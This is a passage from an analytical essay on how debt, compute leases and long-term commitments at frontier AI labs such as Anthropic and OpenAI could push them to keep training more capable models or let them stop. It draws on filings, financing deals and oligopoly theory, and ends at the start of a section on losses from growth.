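# Whether debt will keep AI labs pursuing frontier capability or make them stop

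## How frontier AI is financed and what stopping would mean

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are the most capable available or close to it. Their largest expense is compute, meaning huge numbers of specialized chips and the data centers and electricity to run them. Google DeepMind has a parent company with large profits to pay for this. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, and in 2025 and 2026 both signed contracts to pay for computing capacity many years ahead, expecting their revenue to keep growing very fast. Suppliers then borrowed against such contracts to buy chips and build data centers.

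People disagree about how this borrowing affects the pursuit of frontier capability, meaning the effort to build models that exceed the best ones available. Some argue that a lab with bills this large has to keep building better models, because nothing else will bring in enough revenue to pay those bills. Critics answer that no lab would lose its position if all of them stopped at once, or that labs would race for customers even if they had no debt. Others expect debt to end the race, because lenders will eventually refuse to pay for research. All of these arguments depend on what a lab owes, what happens if it fails to pay, and what it would stop doing.

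### What a lab could stop

A lab could stop training more capable models and keep selling the ones it has. It would still need serving compute, the capacity that answers customers' requests, but much less research compute, the capacity for developing and training models. At Anthropic, research is the larger part. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and the computing and infrastructure cost of research at $9.7 billion. The research figure probably includes other costs as well, because the two add up to $12.1 billion, while *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts total compute and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of the company's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion. Even of that smaller total, serving customers accounts for little more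 than a quarter.

A milder step is to slow the growth of research compute. The lab keeps training better models but signs smaller contracts for later years. It still owes nearly the same amount for capacity already under contract, and outsiders might not notice the change for a long time.

The lab could instead leave the frontier and sell other services, such as small, cheap models, software built on another company's model, or its own spare computing capacity. The new business would need to earn enough to cover the bills the lab took on for its frontier work.

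Finally, all the labs could agree to stop training together. Each would face the same bills as if it had stopped alone, but would be less likely to lose customers, who would have no better model to switch to. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these acts as evidence about another. For example, a lab that trims its orders for 2029 has not shown that it could afford to stop training in 2027.

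### Who owes what to whom

Customers pay labs, and labs pay the owners of computing capacity. Some of those owners are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which build data centers partly out of their own profits. Others are neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. A neocloud may rent its building from a developer, who has a construction loan to repay. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom are paid when the chips ship, but they have increasingly offered backstops, which are promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds are at the end of the chain, and the interest they receive depends on the labs' customers, several contracts away.

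The consequences of a missed payment depend on the type of contract. If a company misses an interest or principal payment on a bond or loan, its creditors can usually demand the whole debt at once and, if it can't pay, force it into bankruptcy, where they are repaid before shareholders. If it misses a lease payment, the owner of the chips or building takes them back and claims the lost rent, so the owner's loss depends mostly on what the next tenant will pay.

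A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the lab uses it. It binds the lab much as debt does, but it may not appear as debt on the balance sheet, particularly before the supplier has delivered any capacity. If the lab doesn't pay, the supplier can cut off its access, sue for the shortfall and rent the capacity to another customer.

Equity differs from debt because shareholders have no right to any payment, so a lab cannot default on them. If the lab does badly, their shares lose value. When Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering on November 18, it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $79 billion before fees, and Anthropic never has to repay that money.

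Real contracts mix these forms. Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent on one chip lease. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if issued during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the principal every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic can therefore postpone paying cash, but at 9 percent, each billion dollars of postponed rent becomes a debt of about $1.56 billion in five years.

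The suppliers are also shareholders, and some of their money comes with conditions that reward growth. Zinner lists up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request from Google through 2030 if it meets revenue targets for the preceding twelve months, and up to $15 billion from Amazon, released $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. A lab that stopped expanding could lose access to that money even if it had made all its payments.

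### The $34.5 billion chip financing

In June 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, intended to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity to frontier labs. The first transaction, worth $35 billion, was for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and $34.5 billion of it is debt.

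Anthropic leases the racks of chips for five years instead of borrowing this money itself. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows from investors, buys the racks and rents them to Anthropic, then uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt. According to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, an Apollo business called Atlas SP Partners formed the vehicle. Keeping the lease, the racks and the debt in one company lets lenders see which payments and assets back their loans. They lend the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with some $24 billion due to be lent by summer 2027, so that they never have much money on loan without chips they could seize.

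The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches, with different claims:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop | Place in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Ahead of B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Ahead of B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Behind A1 and A2 |

The rates give a rough idea of the rent. If Treasury yields are 4 percent, a full year's interest on the whole sum is about $2.1 billion. If the vehicle also repays the principal in five equal annual installments (the actual schedule may differ), it needs about $8.2 billion a year in rent from Anthropic. In November 2025, when Anthropic announced the buildout that this deal pays for, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. By May 2026 it was above $47 billion, enough to make the same rent bearable.

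If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease itself or arrange a sale of the racks. For example, the vehicle might still owe $20 billion to the A lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders. If the racks then sell for $12 billion, the A lenders take all of it, Broadcom pays them the missing $8 billion, and the B lenders get nothing from the sale. If the racks sell for $22 billion, the A lenders recover everything, Broadcom pays nothing, and the B lenders get the remaining $2 billion. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion.

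The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders. On $24 billion, the gap is worth $660 million a year, which is small compared with the rent. It is more striking that anyone lent the $4.5 billion at all, since it is backed only by Anthropic's rent and a second claim on some used chips.

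Broadcom takes the risk because it wants to sell chips. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, compared the backstop to the financing that Nvidia has given its customers, and called it the bigger gamble because Broadcom has smaller financial reserves. Broadcom said in April that use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success," as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The backstop should work well if Anthropic alone gets into trouble, since another lab would probably want the racks. It would protect less against an industry-wide slump, when used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's sales would be falling.

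Separate loans pay for the buildings that house the chips. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1,428 megawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents this capacity and supplies it to Anthropic. The debt per megawatt is less than a third of the debt per megawatt on the chips. The largest loan, $5.7 billion, went to the Meridian Arc site. River Bend and Lake Mariner each received a little over $3 billion, and Barber Lake and Abernathy each received less than $2 billion.

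At Lake Mariner, the developer, TeraWulf, promises to finish the buildings. Fluidstack then pays rent under a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options, and Google backs those payments. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missing rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charged 7.75 percent interest, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

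Together the chip and building loans come to nearly $50 billion. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from this that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders pulled back that autumn, after Epoch AI had reached this conclusion, but a much larger deal did follow it. In late October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new vehicle, again leasing chips to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Three banks are arranging the senior loans, Blackstone has committed money to the junior ones, and Broadcom supports the value of the chips up to the amount of the senior debt.

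Under this structure, Anthropic owes rent whether the chips train a new model, serve customers or stand idle. Lenders do care about Anthropic's revenue, because it pays the rent, so a halt in training could matter to them if it reduced that revenue.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a public share offering, on October 26, 2026. Press reports of its compute commitments differed widely because the first version of the filing left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so readers added up the figures themselves. One article was titled *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote "roughly $800b".

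Later versions filled in the missing figures. The November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

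That total is a poor guide to what Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Its firmest commitments are to three hyperscalers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver. It can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if the capacity never arrives.

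The agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one of the least binding commitments. SpaceXAI is to supply up to $120.5 billion of capacity by 2029, at a price that reaches about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Three months at the full rate is a little over $9 billion, so after March less than a tenth of the $120.5 billion is binding. In the amendment of November 2, when total commitments stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion carried termination rights or depended on conditions still to be met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), which leaves about $680 billion in firmer commitments.

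Very little of this is recorded as ordinary investment. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies carry the chips and buildings on their books and can borrow to pay for them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

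Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it is obliged to pay others. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned. That is a little over one percent of its $900.9 billion of obligations. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a fixed minimum. It states in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

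The near-term commitments are less alarming, because Anthropic could meet the next year's out of savings and have more than half of its cash left. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate, and the compute and lease payments due over the following year would slightly exceed that. But Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale added $79 billion.

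If $70.7 billion is due in the first year and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, payments after the first year rise to an average of about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its autumn 2026 level, it would fall well short of that, even if the company had no other costs. To meet these contracts, Anthropic would need to increase its revenue or raise more equity, and it has a few years to do so.

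OpenAI's stated commitments are larger and less clearly defined. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. One of the largest announced by then was $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a compute target of around $600 billion by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so the second is not simply a cut to the first. Altman's figure also did not separate minimum payments from plans and options, and Anthropic's filing shows how much that distinction can matter. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $25 billion in February 2026.

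### Debt's share of the spending, and how long chips last

The share of the industry's capital spending that comes from borrowing depends on which company's books are counted. Anthropic's books record its TPU deal as a lease, with no bond for the chips, but the vehicle that owns the chips used debt for nearly the whole purchase. Hyperscalers that pay for data centers out of profits lower the industry average, and neoclouds raise it because they borrow more.

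Most industry-wide estimates are forecasts. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley analysts projected $2.9 trillion of spending on data centers from 2025 through 2028, with hyperscalers paying for about half from their own cash. Private credit, corporate bonds and securitized loans would supply roughly $1.15 trillion, or 40 percent. A lower figure of one third also circulates, but it is unclear whether it describes 2026 or is a forecast for 2027. A forecast would include loans that nobody has made yet, which cannot bind a lab today, so the figure is weak evidence of what labs already owe until the year is settled.

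Lenders also have to judge how long chips will keep their value. Chips sometimes break, but more often they lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money and power. Companies account for this loss through depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years they expect to use the chips. The large cloud companies have mostly assumed five or six years for servers, and Amazon shortened its assumption from six years to five for some of its equipment in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Over five years, $34.5 billion of chips costs $6.9 billion a year. If the chips are worth running for only three years, the annual cost is $11.5 billion, and a lender who seizes them in the fourth year gets very little.

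Building leases and power contracts last longer than chip leases. Lake Mariner's first lease runs ten years, and some of the power deals in Anthropic's filing run twenty, four times as long as its chip leases. So when the first TPU leases end, much of the rent on the buildings will remain to be paid, and a lab that no longer wanted new chips would have to find another use for the space.

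## The argument that debt obliges labs to keep expanding

Some critics of the AI buildout hold a lock-in account, in which labs have taken on so much debt and committed to buy so much compute that they can no longer afford to stop expanding. In this account, a lab signs contracts for more capacity than its current revenue can pay for. It owes the same amount even if revenue falls short, so it has to earn more, and it expects to do that by selling better models. Rivals soon match each model, so the lab has to train another. Its suppliers have to refinance their loans, and lenders agree only if they expect more growth. Chip makers, builders and governments also come to depend on the expansion and want it to continue.

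David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia, made part of this argument in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025). He noted that companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of AI data centers, while ChatGPT brought in about $12 billion a year and Anthropic about $5 billion. He concluded that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, could justify such plans. In his view, Microsoft and Amazon seemed content to get more customers using existing models, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave had joined what he called a debt-fueled "second push". That fits the lock-in account, but the causation could run the other way, since a company that expects AGI soon has more reason to borrow. Cahn also believed that model progress had tapered off, which turned out to be wrong.

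Technology writer M.G. Siegler made a stronger claim about OpenAI the same year in *AGI or Bust*, arguing that it had signed so many huge deals that moderately successful AI could no longer pay for them. In Siegler's view, the company now had to create trillions of dollars of market value or fail, and its failure would hurt many others. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a similar loop in general terms, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and the hope of productivity brings in more finance. Herrera warns that such a path can become hard to reverse, but his framework is conceptual and he doesn't test it on data.

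### Bills that depend on future revenue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the danger of ordering too much compute in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported on February 14. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing about tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Amodei would have to order compute based on $1 trillion in annual revenue well before Anthropic earned it, and commit for about five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

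Surprisingly small forecasting errors would produce far worse shortfalls. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of that year's compute bill. If tenfold growth came one year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

The remark partly supports the lock-in account by showing how a lab could sign contracts that would ruin it unless its revenue multiplied. But Amodei was explaining why Anthropic was ordering less than tenfold growth would require, because he preferred to risk turning customers away. The prospect of fixed bills therefore restrains a lab before it signs a contract, and can push it to expand only after it has signed.

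Anthropic has since committed to so much spending that, just to cover the payments due from autumn 2027 through 2030, its revenue would have to average more than 70 percent above its autumn 2026 level. That is a modest increase for a company that grew almost sevenfold in less than a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was even ahead of Amodei's tenfold path, at an annual rate of $68 billion, when that path would have put it at about $42 billion in mid-August. The commitments become dangerous if growth stops soon, and a lab that gave up training would have to consider that possibility.

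Estimates for the whole industry imply a larger gap. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need in 2030. The paper raises this to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that chips last one to three years. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) compares the buildout to a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company with borrowed money and count on its earnings to repay the loans. Dubach estimated 2025 AI revenue at $40 to $60 billion and spending on AI infrastructure at about $300 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone exceeded his 2025 revenue estimate for the whole industry. These totals show how much growth investors are counting on, but not which company would have to keep training if that growth failed to arrive.

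### The short earning life of a model

A lab could try to pay its bills by selling the models it already has. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of why this looks tempting. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, and the company as a whole loses $7 billion. If it skipped the next model, it would have $3 billion left over.

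Patel replied that the profit would last about two months, until the lab no longer had the best model and its margins disappeared. Amodei had already said much the same about a lab that only serves its current models, saying "you don't have any demand because you'll fall behind". But he didn't accept that labs can make money only while models keep improving. He expects three or four labs to survive, with models different enough to keep prices above costs, much as the big cloud companies do now.

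Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, gave a similar account of the timing in June 2026. He wrote that labs recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison 2026). Suppose a model costs $5 billion and, after serving costs, earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it and $200 million a month afterward. If the rival takes five months, the model has recouped its cost by then. If the lab releases the model two months late and the rival still arrives on schedule, the model has earned only $3 billion by then, and the remaining $2 billion takes another ten months.

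A lab with long contracts therefore cannot cover its payments with revenue from a single model. If each model leads for four months, a five-year chip lease spans fifteen successive models. The lab has to sign the lease before it knows whether the later models will be any good.

Ball gave no figures, and he had an interest, having just announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to work for the company. He was objecting to government delays. Evans (2026) reported at the time that the US government was limiting Anthropic's latest models to about 100 companies and agencies and had similarly restricted OpenAI's. Ball's description is still plausible, and it agrees with what Amodei and Patel said about falling behind. But the speed at which margins fall matters a great deal, because a model that kept half its margin for two years would give a lab much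 more freedom to stop than one that lost nearly all of it in a few months.

### Lenders, suppliers and governments

Many of the loans behind the buildout fall due before the borrower has earned enough to repay them, so the borrower needs a new loan to pay off the old one. Lenders' expectations then matter as much as past payments. The neocloud CoreWeave pays about 7 percent interest on most of its debt, but *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15 to 16 percent. Replacing $10 billion of debt at 7 percent with debt at 15 percent would raise a company's yearly interest from $700 million to $1.5 billion. *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among AI lenders in October. Their fear might well grow if a major lab announced an end to frontier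 training.

This pressure reaches labs mostly through their suppliers. A lab has nothing to refinance if its rent pays off a chip loan during the lease. A neocloud or data center developer often has debt to refinance, and if it can't, the lab may face higher rents on its next contracts or lose capacity it was counting on. Lenders can also refuse to fund a lab that is still expanding. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns before each one. A lab has to show growth to get funding for the next step, but investors can stop at each step.

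Suppliers have their own reasons to want more training. Because most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, a halt to training would remove much of its demand for chips. Siegler described how trouble at OpenAI could lower Nvidia's sales and share price, bring down the rest of the stock market, and lead investors to press the big technology companies to cut their own spending. The government might then rescue OpenAI to prevent a wider slump. Owners who expect a rescue have one more reason to take risks.

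The US economy depends on AI investment enough to make officials reluctant to see the industry shrink. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, puts AI investment at 3.6 percent of US output, against 2.2 percent for railroads at their peak. Dubach says that AI-related investment accounted for essentially all US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Yet this dependence did not stop the US government from restricting new models in June 2026, when labs badly wanted to sell them.

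### Why a lab's owners might prefer a bad bet

Debt can also change which projects a company's owners want. Suppose a lab owes 60. If it serves its existing models, it earns 70 for certain. If it bets on a new frontier model, it earns 150 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise, which averages 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 20 = 59. A lab without debt should serve its existing models.

With the debt, the owners keep only 10 if the lab serves. If it bets and wins, they keep 150 − 60 = 90. If it bets and loses, the lenders take the 20 and the owners get nothing, but limited liability means the owners don't have to repay the missing 40. The bet is therefore worth 0.3 × 90 = 27 to the owners on average, so they prefer it. The lenders, who would have received 60, now get 32 on average. The owners gain 17 from the bet and the lenders lose 28, a combined loss of 11.

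Economists call this incentive risk shifting, because the owners shift the losses to the lenders. It depends on how much the lab owes:

| Debt | Owners get from serving | Owners get from betting | Lenders get from serving | Lenders get from betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 36 | 30 | 23 |
| 60 | 10 | 27 | 60 | 32 |
| 80 | 0 | 21 | 70 | 38 |

At a debt of 30, the owners still have too much to lose by betting, so they serve. They switch to the bet once the debt passes about 36. At 80, serving can't cover the debt, so the owners get nothing unless they bet. This case is closest to the lock-in account. If a lab has signed contracts that only growth can pay for, playing safe also leads to default, but more slowly.

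Anthropic was not in that position in late 2026. It had enough cash to cover well over a year of payments, and its owners would have borne most of the loss from a bad bet. If its revenue stopped growing, the payments due after 2027 would use up that cash and the incentive would strengthen.

Risk shifting explains a lab's decision to train a new frontier model only if training it is worth less than serving the old ones. If training is worth more, as many people at the labs think, a lab with no debt would do it too. To show risk shifting, one would need to find an indebted lab funding research that it forecasts will probably lose money.

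### Brander and Lewis on debt and competition

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, applied the same idea to competing firms. In their model, two firms sell competing products. Each firm first chooses how much debt to take on. Then, knowing each other's debt but not how strong demand will be, both choose how much to produce. Once demand is known, each repays its debt from its profit if it can.

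A firm's operating profit R depends on its own output q₁, its rival's output q₂, and the state of demand z. If the firm owes D, its owners choose q₁ to maximize

V = ∫ [R(q₁, q₂, z) − D] f(z) dz, for z from ẑ up to its highest possible value.

Here f(z) is the probability density of z, and ẑ is the level of demand at which R equals D, so the firm can repay its debt with nothing left over. If demand is below ẑ, the firm defaults, the lenders take whatever it earned, and the owners get zero however low demand falls. The integral therefore leaves out those cases.

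The owners raise output until one more unit would add nothing, on average, to what they receive. In the usual case, that extra unit makes money when demand is strong and loses money when demand is weak. More debt raises ẑ, so the owners stop counting the weakest levels of demand they had still cared about, where the extra unit lost the most. Another unit is now profitable on average over the remaining levels, so they produce more. Brander and Lewis compare the firm to a football team that is behind late in a game and takes chances because it can't do worse than lose.

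In an invented example, two rival firms have no production costs. The price is 60 minus their total output if demand is strong and 48 minus their total output if it is weak, with equal chances. If neither firm has debt, both plan for the average, 54 minus total output. Each produces 18 and makes an expected profit of 324. If one firm owes 300, it can't repay when demand is weak, whatever it produces, so its owners plan only for strong demand and it produces 22. Its rival expects this to push the price down and cuts its own output to 16. The indebted firm's expected profit, before any payment to lenders, rises to 352, and its rival's falls to 256.

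Debt therefore gives a firm an advantage, because rivals can see that it will expand, so they produce less. But the rival can borrow too. If both firms owe 300, each produces 20 and makes 280, which is less than either made without debt. Brander and Lewis describe this as a magnified version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. They add that debt would not affect the firms' total value if their output were fixed, for example by a quota.

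AI labs resemble the firms in Brander and Lewis's model in some ways. There are only a few of them, and they have to order capacity before they know how much customers will want. Amodei has mentioned Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, and the model assumes this kind of competition. But output in the model means units of a finished product, and the firms' capital is fixed. Because the model doesn't cover research, it gives a reason to expect indebted labs to order and sell more computing capacity, but little reason to expect them to train better models.

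### When debt makes competition milder

Showalter (1995), in a comment also titled *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, found that the result can reverse if firms compete by setting prices. If demand is uncertain, a firm with heavy debt ignores the cases in which demand is weak. It can charge more in the remaining cases, so it raises its price, which gives its rival room to do the same. If costs are uncertain instead, the indebted firm ignores the cases in which costs are high. It plans for low costs and cuts its price, and its rival then cuts its price too.

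Labs do set prices, and both their demand and their costs are hard to predict. Amodei considers demand harder to predict, and he told Patel that forecasting it is "hellish" for labs. If he is right, Showalter's model implies that debt would make labs charge more and compete less fiercely. But the cost of running a model of a given ability has also fallen very fast, and uncertainty about that cost would push prices down.

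Studies of research by indebted firms mostly suggest that debt does not lock firms into spending more. *Strategic Debt and Patent Races* (Jensen and Showalter, 2001) models two firms racing to make the same discovery. In the model, a firm that borrows more spends less on research in total, because each borrowed dollar displaces more than a dollar of the owners' money. But the model assumes that a firm repays its debt only if it wins the race, whereas a lab owes rent on its chips even if a rival wins. The paper also examines 871 firms from 1991 to 2000 and finds that those with more debt spent less on research. *Debt, Innovation, and Growth* (Geelen, Hajda and Morellec, 2019) likewise concludes that debt reduces innovation by established firms, through debt overhang, but finds that it helps new firms enter.

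Most evidence from ordinary markets is also inconsistent with Brander and Lewis's argument. Oechssler and Schuhmacher (2001) reviewed earlier studies in *The Limited Liability Effect in Experimental Duopoly Markets* and found that most suggest debt softens competition. In one study of supermarket chains that took on heavy debt in buyouts, local prices rose if rivals also had heavy debt and fell if rivals had little. Another study found that heavily indebted firms in concentrated industries were more likely to close plants and less likely to invest.

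Oechssler and Schuhmacher then ran an experiment with 96 people, half of whom played a quantity-setting game like that of Brander and Lewis. Theory predicted that all 48 would choose high debt, but 31 of them chose low debt. A player's debt affected how much that player produced, but it had much less effect on the opponent, who in theory should have produced less.

Supermarkets don't expect their sales to grow tenfold in a year, so the comparison with AI labs is loose. Still, large debts may not make a lab race harder. Povel and Raith (2004) list models in which debt makes firms more aggressive and others in which it makes them less so, depending on details of the contract and the market. Brander and Lewis themselves warned that managers who fear losing their jobs may become very cautious when debts are high. In a later paper, *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (1988), they found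 that a fixed cost of going bankrupt makes indebted firms produce more, while a cost that grows with the size of the shortfall can make output first fall and then rise as debt increases.

### Lenders can see the bet coming

Lenders know about risk shifting. In the example above, ignoring interest, lenders who expect the lab to bet will pay only 32 for its promise to repay 60. They would pay the full 60 if the lab could convince them that it would serve its existing models instead. Because the lab can't, its owners lose 28 at the outset, which gives them good reason to accept a covenant, a term in the loan contract that restricts what the borrower may do.

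Brander and Lewis left covenants out of their model. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* reports that debt makes firms compete less aggressively if lenders design the best contract they can, because financing costs then outweigh the effect of limited liability. Borrowers and lenders can also renegotiate the contract later. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* shows that renegotiation can undo a firm's commitment to compete aggressively if both sides know the same facts, but generally not if one side knows more than the other. Labs know much more than their lenders about how well their next model is likely to work.

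Defenders of the lock-in account can answer that the people who lend for AI chips often have no loan contract with the lab, as in Anthropic's chip lease of June 2026. Broadcom, whose backstop protects most of the lenders in that deal, would normally want Anthropic to be cautious, but it also earns money by selling more chips. Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic money on the condition that it grows. The companies with the most power to restrain a risky lab often profit from its expansion.

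Lenders also might not want a covenant against frontier training. If they believe that a lab needs the revenue from new models to pay its rent, they may fear a halt in training more than the risk of continuing it.

### Payments the lab owes either way

Another objection relies on the standard economic principle that a company should ignore costs it can no longer avoid. If a lab owes $10 billion in rent whether or not it trains a new model, it should subtract the $10 billion from both options and choose the one that earns more. On that reasoning, the commitments can't affect the choice.

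Risk shifting is one exception, since the owners don't pay the whole bill if the lab fails. A more ordinary exception applies even to a lab in no danger of default, because using capacity it has already paid for on one more training run costs very little extra. In Amodei's simplified model, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and trains new models with the other half. If customers want only $90 billion worth of service, serving them takes $30 billion of the compute. The lab loses $10 billion that year, but it has $70 billion of compute for research instead of $50 billion. As he put it, the lab decides how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much of it goes to research.

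This seems to be the most convincing part of the lock-in account, because it doesn't assume that owners are desperate or lenders careless. Disappointing sales would normally lead a company to cut research, but a lab that has already paid for its chips may do more of it, at least until the contracts run out. The effect is weaker if the lab can rent its spare capacity to someone else or cancel part of the order, as Anthropic can with SpaceXAI. It would also give the lab little reason to sign new contracts.

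### More revenue without better models

Even if a lab must earn more, it may not need a more capable model. It could find new customers for the models it has, build products around them, or serve them more cheaply. Amodei thinks businesses adopt AI quickly but not instantly, and that trillions of dollars of revenue might arrive one to five years after the technology capable of producing it. If so, much of what existing models could earn is still to come.

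A lab with pressing bills might even do less research. In Amodei's model, if customers want $210 billion worth of service, serving them takes $70 billion of compute and leaves only $30 billion for training. A lab that was short of cash and had customers waiting would want to move chips from training to serving. Amodei also argued that research has diminishing returns. Spending $70 billion on training instead of $50 billion would give the lab 1.4 times as much compute for its next model, but that model would be only slightly better. The extra $20 billion might bring in more if the lab spent it on serving customers or hiring engineers.

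*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* goes further and suggests that customers may stay with a lab even when a better model exists elsewhere, because a business that has spent months connecting a model to its systems, testing it and training staff will be reluctant to switch. The paper wrongly assumed in 2025 that capabilities were leveling off. Its point about the difficulty of switching could still be right, but Anthropic's contracts give it little support, since many customers pay by use and can leave at short notice.

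Those who believe in lock-in can reply that slow adoption helps only the labs that stay in front. A bank that starts using AI in 2028 will probably choose among the best models of 2028, and a lab that stopped training in 2026 would get little of that business, however good its model was at the time. But this reply assumes that rivals have released something better. If none had, the bank could still choose the 2026 model, and the lab could use the revenue to pay the same bills.

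## The argument that a joint halt would leave every lab where it stood

A lab that has stopped training can keep selling its current model as long as no rival releases a better one. According to the joint-halt argument, if all frontier labs stopped at once, each would keep its position relative to the others and avoid its largest optional expense, so none would have a financial reason to resume.

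In physics, a ball at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a push. A ball balanced on top of a dome is in unstable equilibrium because a small push makes it roll away. A ball on a flat table is in neutral equilibrium because it stays wherever the push leaves it.

Suppose all labs have stopped and one restarts a little frontier training. If it loses money, it will stop again, and the halt is stable. If it makes money, it will train more and the others will follow, so the halt is unstable. If its profit stays the same, the halt is a neutral equilibrium.

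Preserving the labs' relative positions is not enough to make a joint halt neutral. A lab that restarted alone might win its rivals' customers, as the rivalry account predicts. Even without that temptation, labs would have to be able to pay their bills during the halt.

### Losses that come from growth

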